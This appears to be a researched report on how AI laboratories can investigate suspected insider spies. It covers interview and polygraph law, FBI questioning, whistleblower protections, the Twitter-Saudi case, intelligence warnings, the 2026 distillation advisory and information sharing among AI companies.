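A unionised employee may ask for a representative at any interview that he reasonably believes could lead to discipline. The Supreme Court upheld this right in *NLRB v. Weingarten* (1975). If he asks, the company must wait for the representative, cancel the interview, or let him choose between continuing alone and having no interview. The representative may advise him and clarify questions but may not turn the meeting into a negotiation.

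In 2000 the National Labor Relations Board extended to non-union workers the right to have a representative at an interview that could lead to discipline, but it withdrew the extension in 2004. Few AI researchers have a recognised union, so most face these interviews alone unless the company lets them bring a lawyer.

### Where an employer's powers stop

**Detention.** An employer that confines an employee against his will commits false imprisonment. Threatening to dismiss him does not usually count as confinement, but locking the door or posting a guard in front of it does. In *Fermino v. Fedco* (1994), a California shop clerk said managers and security staff had held her in a windowless room for more than an hour over a missing $4.95. The state's supreme court allowed her to sue. California lets a private person arrest someone for a felony, but the arrest is unlawful if nobody committed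 the felony, however strong the suspicion was.

**Personal devices.** The company needs the employee's consent to search a phone or laptop that he owns. It can usually dismiss him for refusing, but in California a demand for everything on his phone may violate his constitutional right to privacy. A narrower request, such as one to check a single cloud account for company files while he watches, is easier to justify, and he is more likely to agree to it.

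**Records held by others.** An employer may not obtain bank or phone records by deception. Hewlett-Packard's investigators did this in 2006 and found the person they were looking for.

In January of that year the news site CNET published details of Hewlett-Packard's confidential strategy discussions, and the company's chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, had investigators look for the source. Contractors obtained the call records of directors, nine journalists and two employees. Investigators also followed people and used a false name to send a CNET reporter an email with hidden tracking software.

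An in-house lawyer asked whether the method of getting phone records was above board. The company's security manager thought it was "on the edge" but acceptable, and the lawyer replied that he should not have asked.

The records pointed to a director, George Keyworth. When Dunn told the board in May, another director, Thomas Perkins, resigned in protest at the investigation and later pressed the company to disclose why he had left. By the end of September Dunn and the general counsel had resigned, and in October California charged Dunn, the in-house lawyer and three outside investigators with felonies. A judge dismissed the charges against Dunn, and no one went to prison in the state case. One contractor pleaded guilty to federal crimes and later received three months in prison. Hiring outsiders to do the work protected neither Hewlett-Packard's officers nor its reputation. Congress responded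 to the scandal with a law that makes obtaining telephone records by deception punishable by up to ten years in prison.

### The law on lie detectors

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while he answers questions. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally bars private employers from using one to screen applicants or test existing staff, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). Under the ban, an employer may not even ask someone to take a test. An employer also may not punish someone for refusing, according to the official workplace poster, *US Dept. of Labor Employee Rights*.

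The act makes an exception for ongoing investigations of economic loss, and the U.S. Code names "unlawful industrial espionage" as an example. A company may then ask an employee to take a test if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is investigating a specific incident that caused it economic loss or injury.
2. The employee had access to the property in question.
3. The company reasonably suspects that he was involved.
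4. It gives him a signed statement, at least 48 hours beforehand, that identifies the loss, his access and the reasons for suspecting him.

A suspect may consult a lawyer before a polygraph test, read the questions in advance and stop at any time. The examiner must hold any licence that the state requires and may not ask about religion, politics, sex or union views. The company can't dismiss the suspect because of the result, or because he refused the test, without other evidence, though the evidence that justified requesting the test may count. The company may tell the FBI about a confession to a crime but may not hand over the rest of the results.

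If someone copies a laboratory's model weights and the logs point to three engineers' accounts, the laboratory could probably ask those three engineers to take a polygraph test, but not the other 200 people with access. It could not test an engineer merely because a suspicious recruiter had written to him, since the laboratory would not yet have lost anything. The Department of Labor notes that the federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act leaves stricter state laws in force. California, for example, requires the employer to tell the engineer in writing that he may refuse.

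The act does not apply to the government as an employer. It also lets federal agencies test some of their contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes, including people who work on FBI contracts, and has similar provisions for defence, nuclear-weapons and intelligence work. An AI engineer assigned to an NSA project might therefore face a government polygraph, but a colleague who trains the commercial model could not.

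Companies probably lose less from the polygraph ban than it appears. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, considered a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. It estimated that a polygraph set to catch eight of them would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people. The council found that polygraph tests about a specific incident did better than chance but were far from perfect.

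### Questioning by the FBI

Lying to an FBI agent, even when not under oath, is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison if the lie is material to the investigation. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that this applies even to a guilty person who simply answers "no." Ding faced no consequences at the time for his denials to Google's investigator, but similar denials to an agent could have led to a separate charge.

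The FBI can get a warrant to search the suspect's phone, which the company may not search, and prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to demand records from his bank. Agents can arrest him if they have probable cause to believe he committed a crime.

The suspect may refuse to talk to government agents, and the government cannot punish him for it. Before agents question someone in custody, they must tell him that he has the right to remain silent and the right to a lawyer. If he asks for a lawyer, they must stop. After prosecutors have formally charged him, he has a right to a lawyer whenever agents question him about those charges, whether or not he is in custody.

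Agents cannot avoid these limits by having the company ask their questions. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using statements that police officers had made under threat of dismissal. In 2019, a federal judge in New York applied the same reasoning to Gavin Black, a Deutsche Bank trader, because the government had in effect directed the bank's investigation. The judge gave Black no relief because prosecutors had not used his statements against him. Still, a company that wants its interview to be useful in court should be able to show that it decided on its own to hold the interview.

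### When the suspect may be a whistleblower

A leak to a regulator can leave the same record in a company's logs as a leak to a foreign service, because in both cases somebody opened a document and copied it. Several laws protect the person who went to the regulator:

- The federal trade-secret statute gives immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
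- A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff under this rule.
- Since January 2026, California has barred developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company.

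These laws do not create a general right to give secrets to the press. Labour law protects employees who talk to reporters about their working conditions, but a researcher who sends model weights to a journalist has little protection, whatever his motive.

Trying to identify a whistleblower can lead to fines even if the attempt fails. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to identify the author of an anonymous letter about an executive he had hired. They failed, but British regulators fined Staley about £640,000 in 2018, and New York's regulator fined the bank $15 million.

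An inquiry is especially delicate if the suspect has complained about security. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, some time after he had given board members his memo about the company's weak defences. The company accused him of leaking a document. He said it contained nothing sensitive and that his memo was a major reason for the dismissal, which OpenAI denied.

An employee who has filed a complaint can still be investigated, and a real spy could file one as cover. Before anyone questions a suspect, a lawyer outside the security team should check the logs for signs of a protected report. The company can ask the suspect what he copied and where the copies went, but it should avoid asking whether he has spoken to a regulator.

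### The two Twitter employees who helped Saudi Arabia

By 2014, anonymous Twitter accounts were embarrassing the Saudi royal family, and Saudi officials wanted to know who ran them. In her sworn *Criminal Complaint* of November 2019, FBI agent Letitia Wu describes how the officials cultivated two Twitter employees who could look up the accounts' owners.

Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, so his first contacts with the Saudis were part of his job. In April 2014, a public relations firm for the Saudi embassy asked him to verify a news personality's account. In June, he arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. The visitors included Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now the crown prince.

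In December Abouammo met Binasaker in London, where Binasaker gave him a Hublot watch. Abouammo later tried to sell it for $42,000, according to *United States v. Abouammo* (Bress and Lee, 2024). Within a week of the meeting, Abouammo had looked up the email address behind @mujtahidd, an anonymous critic with more than a million followers. Binasaker wired $100,000 to the bank account of Abouammo's relative in Lebanon in February 2015. Binasaker made two more payments of that size after Abouammo left Twitter for a job in Seattle that May.

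Twitter had rules against much of this. Its contracts barred outside work that created a conflict of interest, and staff had to report any gift worth more than $100. But Twitter relied on employees to report themselves. A former colleague told BuzzFeed News that nobody had warned the team that governments might approach them.

The other recruit, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running. In February 2015 Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi marketing company, called him, received his CV and had dinner with him. He then posted a photograph of the two of them on Twitter. In May Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than 12 hours. The FBI later found messages on his Twitter laptop in which he told his wife that the office of a member of the royal family had asked him to come.

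A week later he began looking up users. By November 18 he had opened the private data of more than 6,000 people, about 5,500 of them on one day in June. His job gave him no reason to open any of it. In notes that the FBI found in his Apple account, he asked for a permanent position and complained that others had taken credit for his work. "The issue is not purely financial," he wrote. A company that watched only for unexplained wealth might have missed him.

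#### How Twitter found out

Twitter's systems recorded the lookups, but the company appears to have learned of them from the government. US intelligence agencies had picked up Alzabarah's calls and emails with Binasaker, according to an extract from Hope and Scheck's book *Blood and Oil* (2020). Late in 2015 an FBI agent told Twitter's lawyers that the company had a mole. The agent said the investigation was at an early stage and asked them not to alert Alzabarah.

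The lawyers distrusted the government's requests for user data and called Alzabarah in the next afternoon. The New Republic also reports that the FBI had asked Twitter to hold off. The complaint does not mention this request. Hope and Scheck relied partly on unnamed sources, and Twitter declined to comment to them.

When managers confronted Alzabarah on December 2, he admitted opening the accounts without authorisation and said he had been curious. He worried aloud about his job and visa. Twitter put him on leave, took his laptop and had him escorted out of the building at about 4:29 p.m.

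FBI agents were watching that evening when Alzabarah's friend Nabil Borhanu, a venture capitalist, picked him up at 7:18. Borhanu later testified that he had heard Alzabarah tell Binasaker, "I think they know and I need to leave," according to Courthouse News' *Defense calls feds' case against accused Saudi spy full of holes*. Shortly after midnight, Alzabarah spoke to the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. At about 7 a.m., he boarded a flight with his wife and daughter. He changed planes in Los Angeles and resigned by email during the second flight.

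Hope and Scheck report that Justice Department officials were furious with Twitter. The company did warn him, but the FBI then had almost a day to stop him, including more than six hours when he was waiting in Los Angeles. Agents can watch a suspect on the street without a warrant, but they need probable cause to arrest him, and they may not have had it yet.

Twitter also had a reason not to wait, because Alzabarah could look up more dissidents while he kept his access. Twitter might have protected them without alerting him by removing the lookup tool from every engineer who did not need it and calling this a routine clean-up. Wu says Twitter restricted such access to staff whose duties required it, but only after Alzabarah had left.

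Within a month Alzabarah was working at Binasaker's foundation, on a team that monitored and manipulated social media for the kingdom. He has not returned to face the American charges.

The people he looked up may have fared worse. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that the Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a humanitarian worker, over a satirical Twitter account. Nobody has publicly established that either employee exposed him.

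#### What happened to Abouammo

The FBI did not question Abouammo until October 20, 2018, the day The New York Times published an article about the affair. Two agents found him on his driveway in Seattle, and he talked to them for several hours. He described the watch as "plasticky" and worth about $500, and said a $100,000 payment was for consulting. When they asked for proof, he went upstairs for about half an hour and emailed them an invoice. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while they waited.

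He was free to say nothing and would have been better off doing so. In August 2022 a jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record, and acquitted him on five others. He received 42 months in prison.

An appeals court upheld the former Twitter employee's convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentence because the trial court had used an outdated measure to calculate the victims' losses, Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024) reports. He left prison in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

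A year later, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Abouammo's conviction for the false invoice in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026). Prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco, where the investigating agents worked, but he had committed that crime at home in Seattle and had a right to be tried there. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, including the one for acting as a Saudi agent.

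## Classified intelligence and how warnings reach companies

Twitter learned about Ali Alzabarah from the FBI, after American intelligence agencies had picked up his messages to a Saudi official. A company has no lawful way to collect such messages itself. Governments collect many of them but classify most of what they learn, and few people at an AI company are allowed to receive it. The warnings that do reach the company are often too general to identify anyone.

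### What governments learn abroad

A company can study its own employee, but a government may also be able to study the people trying to recruit him. Government agencies use intercepted communications and human sources inside foreign intelligence services to learn who the officers are, what they write to one another and what their superiors have told them to obtain (their "tasking").

In 1981 and 1982, a single KGB officer in Moscow, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on the Soviet programme to steal Western technology. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the case, later wrote that the documents named more than 200 Soviet officers in the West and gave leads to more than 100 recruits. They also showed which technology the Soviets wanted. An aerospace company might not have learned any of this even from years of monitoring its own engineers.

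An AI company would probably benefit most from learning what foreign intelligence services have told their agents to collect. If it knew that a service wanted its training code more than its model weights, it could restrict access to the code first, without having to suspect anyone in particular.

### Section 702 at the end of 2026

Foreign intelligence officers and the people they use often have accounts with American email and messaging services. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from those providers without a separate warrant for each target. A court approves the rules and the categories of intelligence. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) lists the categories as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking.

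The agencies can therefore target an intelligence officer in Shanghai but not an engineer in San Francisco, even if the engineer is a Chinese citizen, because he is in the United States. But if the officer writes to the engineer, the agencies may obtain the conversation.

The programme had nearly 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, up from almost 292,000 the year before, according to Newsmax's *Trump Urges Extending Foreign Surveillance Program Despite Privacy Concerns* (2026). WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports that, according to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. Neither figure measures how often the programme has exposed a spy inside a company.

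Section 702 has expired, but collection under it continues. The House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 in June 2026, and the authority lapsed on June 12, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. In March, the surveillance court had already approved another year of collection, until March 17, 2027. Providers must still comply until then, and refusing can cost them $250,000 a day.

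Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse of Section 702 had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted Congress to renew it promptly, in case providers began refusing to comply. Senator Mark Warner thought Congress could renew it in 2026 only by attaching it to a larger bill, and Senator Dick Durbin doubted that even this was realistic. At the start of December, negotiators were still working on the annual defence bill, one of the bills it could be attached to.

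Congress is divided mainly over searches for Americans. The FBI can search the collected messages for an American engineer's name without a warrant, and critics want a judge to approve such searches first. A warrant requirement would make it harder to check a vague tip about him, since a tip seldom amounts to probable cause. A warrant amendment that failed in the House on a tied vote in 2024 made an exception for people who consent to the search, so the FBI could still have helped an engineer who feared that a foreign service was targeting him.

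The critics also have recent evidence of misuse. In its March ruling, the court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts access Americans' communications without the approvals and records the law requires. The ruling was still secret in late October.

Section 702 is only one source of intelligence. Agencies can also intercept foreign communications abroad under Executive Order 12333 and recruit human sources, neither of which depends on the expired law.

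### Why so little of it reaches companies

#### Protecting the source

In a hypothetical case, a source in Shanghai reports that an intelligence officer has begun paying an engineer at a San Francisco laboratory. Only four people in the officer's bureau know about the payments. If the laboratory suspends the engineer a week later, the bureau will investigate those four people.

The source may be killed if that warning exposes him. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. An agency may reasonably decide to protect a source even if a laboratory loses some training code, particularly if the source also reports on military plans. The laboratory has no say in that decision.

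Several agencies may have to agree before the government warns a company. The agency that collected the information usually controls who else may see it, so the FBI may need permission from the CIA or an allied government to share it.

A 2015 directive from the Director of National Intelligence gives intelligence agencies a duty to warn people of threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The duty does not cover the theft of model weights.

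#### Clearances and approved rooms

Anyone who receives classified information ordinarily needs a personal clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know that particular information. A chief executive gets no exemption. A company that wants to do classified work also needs a facility clearance, which involves several steps:

1. A government agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, sponsors the company because a contract requires access to classified information. The company can't sponsor itself, and a wish to hear about threats is not normally enough.
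2. The Pentagon's DCSA looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. Several AI companies have taken money from state-backed funds in the Gulf. A minority stake does not automatically rule out a clearance, but the company must disclose a substantial one and may have to keep the investor away from classified work.
3. The senior manager responsible for the company and the officials who run its security programme obtain personal clearances.
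4. The company gets separate approval if it wants to store classified material on its own premises. Discussing the most sensitive intelligence requires a specially accredited room, which is protected against eavesdropping and where visitors leave their phones outside.

The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances without the required contract for selected people who help protect critical infrastructure, which includes information technology. A laboratory's security chief might qualify, and could then hear a briefing in a government building even if the laboratory had no approved room.

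Even if an agency told the security chief which engineer it suspected, he could not repeat the name to an uncleared manager or lawyer, or cite the agency's suspicion in a dismissal letter. He could look for separate evidence in the company's telemetry, but only if the agency agreed and he could do so without revealing why he had chosen that engineer.

### Which AI companies have classified work

Cloud providers have the most experience with classified work. In 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on a Pentagon contract for cloud services at every level of classification, so all four have staff who can handle classified information.

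The specialist laboratories began classified work later. Anthropic's models became available for it in 2024 through Amazon and Palantir, a defence software company. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on the military use of its models, and Anthropic sued. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, and said that OpenAI staff with security clearances would remain involved. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly reached an agreement for classified systems the same month.

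These contracts do not show that a company can receive a warning about its own staff. The cleared engineers may work on a military deployment and have no role in internal security. A facility clearance does bring some regular dealings with the government, because cleared contractors must report suspicious contacts to DCSA, whose counterintelligence staff brief them on threats. But DCSA does not ordinarily oversee commercial models.

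### The routes a warning can take

Agencies have several ways to warn a company, and each one gives up something to protect the source.

| Route | What the company may learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive briefing | That a foreign service is targeting it or one of its staff | The FBI decides whether and when to give one |
| Victim notification | That someone has broken into its network or is about to | It usually concerns hacking |
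| One-time access | Classified details, for a particular meeting | The listener may not repeat them |
| Declassified summary | The substance of a report, without its source | It may omit the detail that would identify the suspect |
| Joint advisory | Methods, warning signs and sometimes the foreign organisation responsible | The foreign service can read it too |

#### Defensive briefings

A defensive briefing is most useful when the person does not know that a foreign agent is cultivating them. Around 2015, the FBI warned Eric Swalwell, then a California congressman, about Fang Fang, a suspected Chinese agent who had helped raise money for his campaign. He cut off contact with her, and nobody accused him of wrongdoing.

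The same briefing would do harm if the employee had already agreed to spy. The FBI might then brief the company's lawyers instead, as it did at Twitter, but it would have to trust them to wait before acting. The FBI may also withhold a warning if it cannot yet tell whether the employee is a target or a recruit.

#### Victim notification

The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, often tell organisations that hackers have entered their networks. They can pass on an internet address or the name of a compromised server without explaining how they found it, and the company can check its own logs.

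Such warnings can still fail to reach the right person. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee about a Russian intrusion and was put through to the help desk. The contractor who took the call was not sure the caller was really an FBI agent. An AI company can avoid this by giving the FBI the name of a senior security contact before any intrusion happens.

A 2019 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's records were too incomplete and unreliable to show whether it had notified every victim.

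#### One-time access and declassified summaries

Agencies sometimes admit people without a regular clearance to a single classified briefing. In 2013 the FBI gave bank executives one-day clearances and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a video conference on who was attacking their websites. This worked because many banks faced the same attacker, and knowing who it was could help them prepare. If an executive learned the name of a suspected employee in such a briefing, that information would be much harder to use.

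A declassified summary is easier to pass on than the full report. Intelligence agencies often write a version of a report that keeps its substance but omits anything that would reveal the source. They call this version a tearline because it was once printed below a line where readers could tear the page and hand over the lower part.

In the Shanghai example, the full report might say that an officer met the engineer in Bangkok on May 3. The summary might say only that a foreign service approaches AI staff at conferences in South-East Asia. The laboratory could use the summary in its travel briefings but could not identify the engineer from it.

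The NSA avoids some of these difficulties by working with companies at an unclassified level. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center has offices outside the agency's secure campus, so company analysts without clearances can visit.

### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory about the copying of American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a standard technique, but the large American AI companies forbid rivals to use it on their models. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They judged that the Chinese government was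 probably aware of the extraction.

According to the advisory, the companies hid their location behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests over many accounts and providers, so no single American company would see the whole campaign. The advisory recommends improving detection, changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, and sharing intelligence across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

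Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs to look for: accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. A provider may quietly send a suspected copier to a weaker model or vary the reasoning in its answers. This is a rare case of the government advising companies to mislead an adversary. A legitimate customer with unusual habits could end up paying for worse answers without knowing why.

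Readers have to take much of the advisory's attribution on trust, and some of its dates are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek drew on a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have merged several periods or meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake does not refute the main accusation, but it shows why companies should check even official warnings against their own records.

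The warning was also late. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, did not send agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" until April, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to share information about these attempts with American AI companies, according to ASIS International. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted the plan would frighten China's laboratories.

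#### Why suspicion about an employee is harder to share

Distillation leaves traces in the American companies' own logs, so agencies can describe it without exposing a human source. The advisory helps every provider at once. A company can act on it by restricting an account, and can restore the account and apologise if it was wrong.

A warning about a named engineer has none of these advantages. Only a handful of people abroad may know about him, so acting on the warning may expose the source. Publishing his name would either ruin an innocent person or alert a guilty one. Even a private warning raises legal questions, because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies may disclose from their records about citizens and permanent residents. Its exceptions allow some disclosures for law enforcement and for other purposes that an agency has published.

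People have lost their jobs over secret accusations they had no fair chance to answer. In the 1950s the aeronautical engineer William Greene lost his clearance, and then his job at a defence contractor, partly because of statements from informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. The case concerned clearances, but an AI company that dismissed an employee based on an agency's private accusation would put that person in much the same position.

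### What the 2015 information-sharing act protects

Companies can also send information to the government and to one another. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages this by protecting those who share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Indicators include the address of a hostile server or a description of malicious software. A defensive measure might be a rule that blocks such a server or such software.

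A company that follows the act's procedures is protected from lawsuits over the sharing and exempt from federal antitrust law. The information it shares is also exempt from public-records requests. Before sharing information, the company must remove personal details that it knows are not directly related to the threat. To get full protection from lawsuits, it must normally send the first report through the Department of Homeland Security's system, so a phone call to an FBI agent may not qualify.

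The act was in force at the start of December 2026, but only until December 11. It had lapsed briefly in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House version of the defence bill would extend the act through 2035 and that 35 business associations supported that provision. In the Senate, Rand Paul insisted that any long renewal include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

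Congress might instead extend the act for a few months in the next temporary funding bill, which was still under negotiation on December 2. If the act lapsed, sharing would remain legal, but companies would lose protection for new disclosures and their lawyers would probably become more cautious.

Even when in force, the act offers little help with suspicions about people. Its definition of a threat indicator includes ways of tricking a legitimate user into "unwittingly" defeating a security control, such as by opening a malicious attachment. That wording does not cover an employee who knowingly helps a foreign intelligence service. If he uploads model weights to an outside server, the server's address may qualify as an indicator, but a colleague's report that a generous stranger has been taking him to dinner would not.

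Protection is less certain for distillation, because the act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use. Copiers who also use false identities or defeat technical safeguards have probably done more than that, so a provider that shared evidence of those methods would have a stronger claim to protection.

### Sharing between AI companies

The main channel between the laboratories is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). xAI, one of the companies whose models the September advisory names as targets, is not a member.

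Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to advanced AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A vulnerability might be a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. The capabilities include help with chemical or biological weapons and with cyberattacks. The Forum says in its *Progress Update* that members have exchanged security flaws and collections of bypass methods, under arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

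Nothing in those categories clearly covers a list of suspected employees, and three kinds of law would make one dangerous.

AI companies compete for the same engineers, so if they agreed not to hire people on a shared list, a court might find that they had broken antitrust law. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies over agreements not to approach one another's staff. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. A security purpose would give AI companies a better defence, but a rumour about an engineer could still keep him out of much of the industry.

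**Privacy.** The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs background checks, can apply to a non-profit group that regularly collects information about people for employers. The Forum might then have to meet accuracy rules and let people dispute their entries, which would reveal to them that they were under suspicion. In Europe, such a list would also have to comply with the GDPR. In 2009, British regulators raided an organisation that kept secret files on more than 3,200 construction workers for prospective employers.

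California law protects a former employer from defamation claims over an honest reference given without malice and based on credible evidence. A laboratory can therefore tell another laboratory that it dismissed an engineer for copying files, if its logs show that he did. Calling him a Chinese agent is much riskier, because the laboratory probably has no evidence of whom he copied them for.

The companies can compare many details about fake recruiters without naming staff, such as the recruiters' websites, payment accounts and opening messages. In a brief on information sharing, Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections. Those would help companies share information about recruiters' methods, but protecting accusations against individual employees would take away some of those employees' legal safeguards.

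### What Memorandum 11 orders

President Trump tried to bring the intelligence agencies and the laboratories closer with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5. Most of it concerns the military's use of AI, but one paragraph deals with protecting the companies.

It orders the Secretary of War, the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, a deadline that fell on October 3. The aim is to secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may include:

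- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses;
- help with vetting personnel;
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security at data centres;
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

Help with vetting could matter most, because a check against intelligence files can separate a real case from many false alarms. But the memorandum says only that partnerships "may" include this help. It does not say who would run the checks, whether employees would have to consent or what an agency could tell the company about a match. Agencies must act within existing law, so the Privacy Act and the rules on classified information still apply.

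The paragraph does not list the FBI among the agencies that must form the partnerships, although the FBI director is one of the memorandum's recipients. The omission is awkward because the bureau would investigate most suspected employees. The memorandum tells agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable". It gives companies no right to assistance and does not promise to sponsor their clearances.

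A company's relations with the government may also affect what warnings it receives. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, and the memorandum mentions threat-intelligence sharing as a possible reason to do so. A laboratory in a dispute with the Pentagon could therefore keep receiving warnings only if an agency granted it a waiver.

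### Protective-security advice in Britain

British companies can get much of the general advice from the National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5. It publishes guidance on spying, insiders and the security of buildings, which firms can read without a clearance. The authority works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which covers computer networks.

Secure Innovation, joint guidance for young technology companies from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and National Cyber Security Centre, says founders should put a board member in charge of security and identify the assets whose loss would do the most harm. They should then control who can reach those assets, and research investors and partners before sharing anything sensitive with them. NPSA's advice on insiders recommends matching the depth of checks to the job, so a company would check someone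 who can copy model weights more closely than someone in marketing. The advice also covers people during their employment and when they leave. NPSA's campaign It's OK to Say encourages staff to report colleagues' worrying behaviour early, when the colleague may need support rather than discipline.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority is part of MI5, so its advice can draw on real investigations without describing them. American companies have to piece together similar material from the FBI, CISA, the NSA and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, although the center joined Britain and other allies in publishing a common version of the Secure Innovation guidance in 2024.

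The British arrangement does not give companies open access to secret intelligence. To hold highly classified material at its own site, a firm still needs a facility clearance and a government contract or sponsor to justify it. A laboratory in London can download the authority's advice on screening engineers, but it depends on MI5 to tell it if one of its engineers is meeting a foreign intelligence officer.

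## Taking a case to the FBI

Government warnings are rare and often vague, so a company may be the first to suspect one of its own staff. It must then decide whether to tell the FBI, which American law seldom requires it to do. A referral brings in agents who can search homes and make arrests, but the company loses control of the outcome.

### From the first alert to a trial

#### The inquiry and the evidence

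A company usually begins with a small internal inquiry run by a lawyer. The lawyer's interviews and conclusions may be privileged, but the underlying logs are not, so prosecutors and later the defence can demand them.

Very few people should know about the inquiry. An engineer at an AI laboratory may be able to read the security team's tickets or ask an internal AI assistant about them, so the team needs a workspace that the engineer can't search.

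Many systems delete their logs after a few weeks or months, so investigators must first stop the deletion. They then make an exact copy of the suspect's work laptop and record the copy's hash, a short string of characters computed from its contents. If anyone later alters the copy, the hash will no longer match. Investigators should work from the copy, since opening files on the original can change the dates showing when the suspect last used them. They also keep a list of everyone who has handled each item.

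NACD, an association of company directors, gives similar advice on network intrusions. It recommends acting quickly, because electronic evidence disappears, and involving the legal team in any report.

#### The first call

The company does not need proof before it calls the FBI. A useful first report covers what the suspect could access, what the logs recorded and whether he plans to travel. An outside lawyer who used to be a prosecutor often makes the call and may describe the case without names at first. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that FBI cyber officials have offered to accept anonymised information from hacking victims in some cases. But in a case about an employee, the FBI can do little until it has his name.

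In 2026 a company has several ways to reach the bureau:

- **The local field office.** Each one has a Private Sector Coordinator, who can put a company in touch with the right squad. Field offices also run counterintelligence task forces with partner agencies.
- **The Office of Private Sector.** This headquarters office leads the FBI's dealings with business, according to GAO's *FBI Should Strengthen Partnerships to Combat Non-Traditional Intelligence Collectors*, an October 2026 review by Congress's audit agency.
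- **The Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC).** More than 800 companies belong to this council, through which the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security share security information. DSAC requires at least $2 billion in annual US revenue and six months of contact with a field office, and existing members vote on each applicant.
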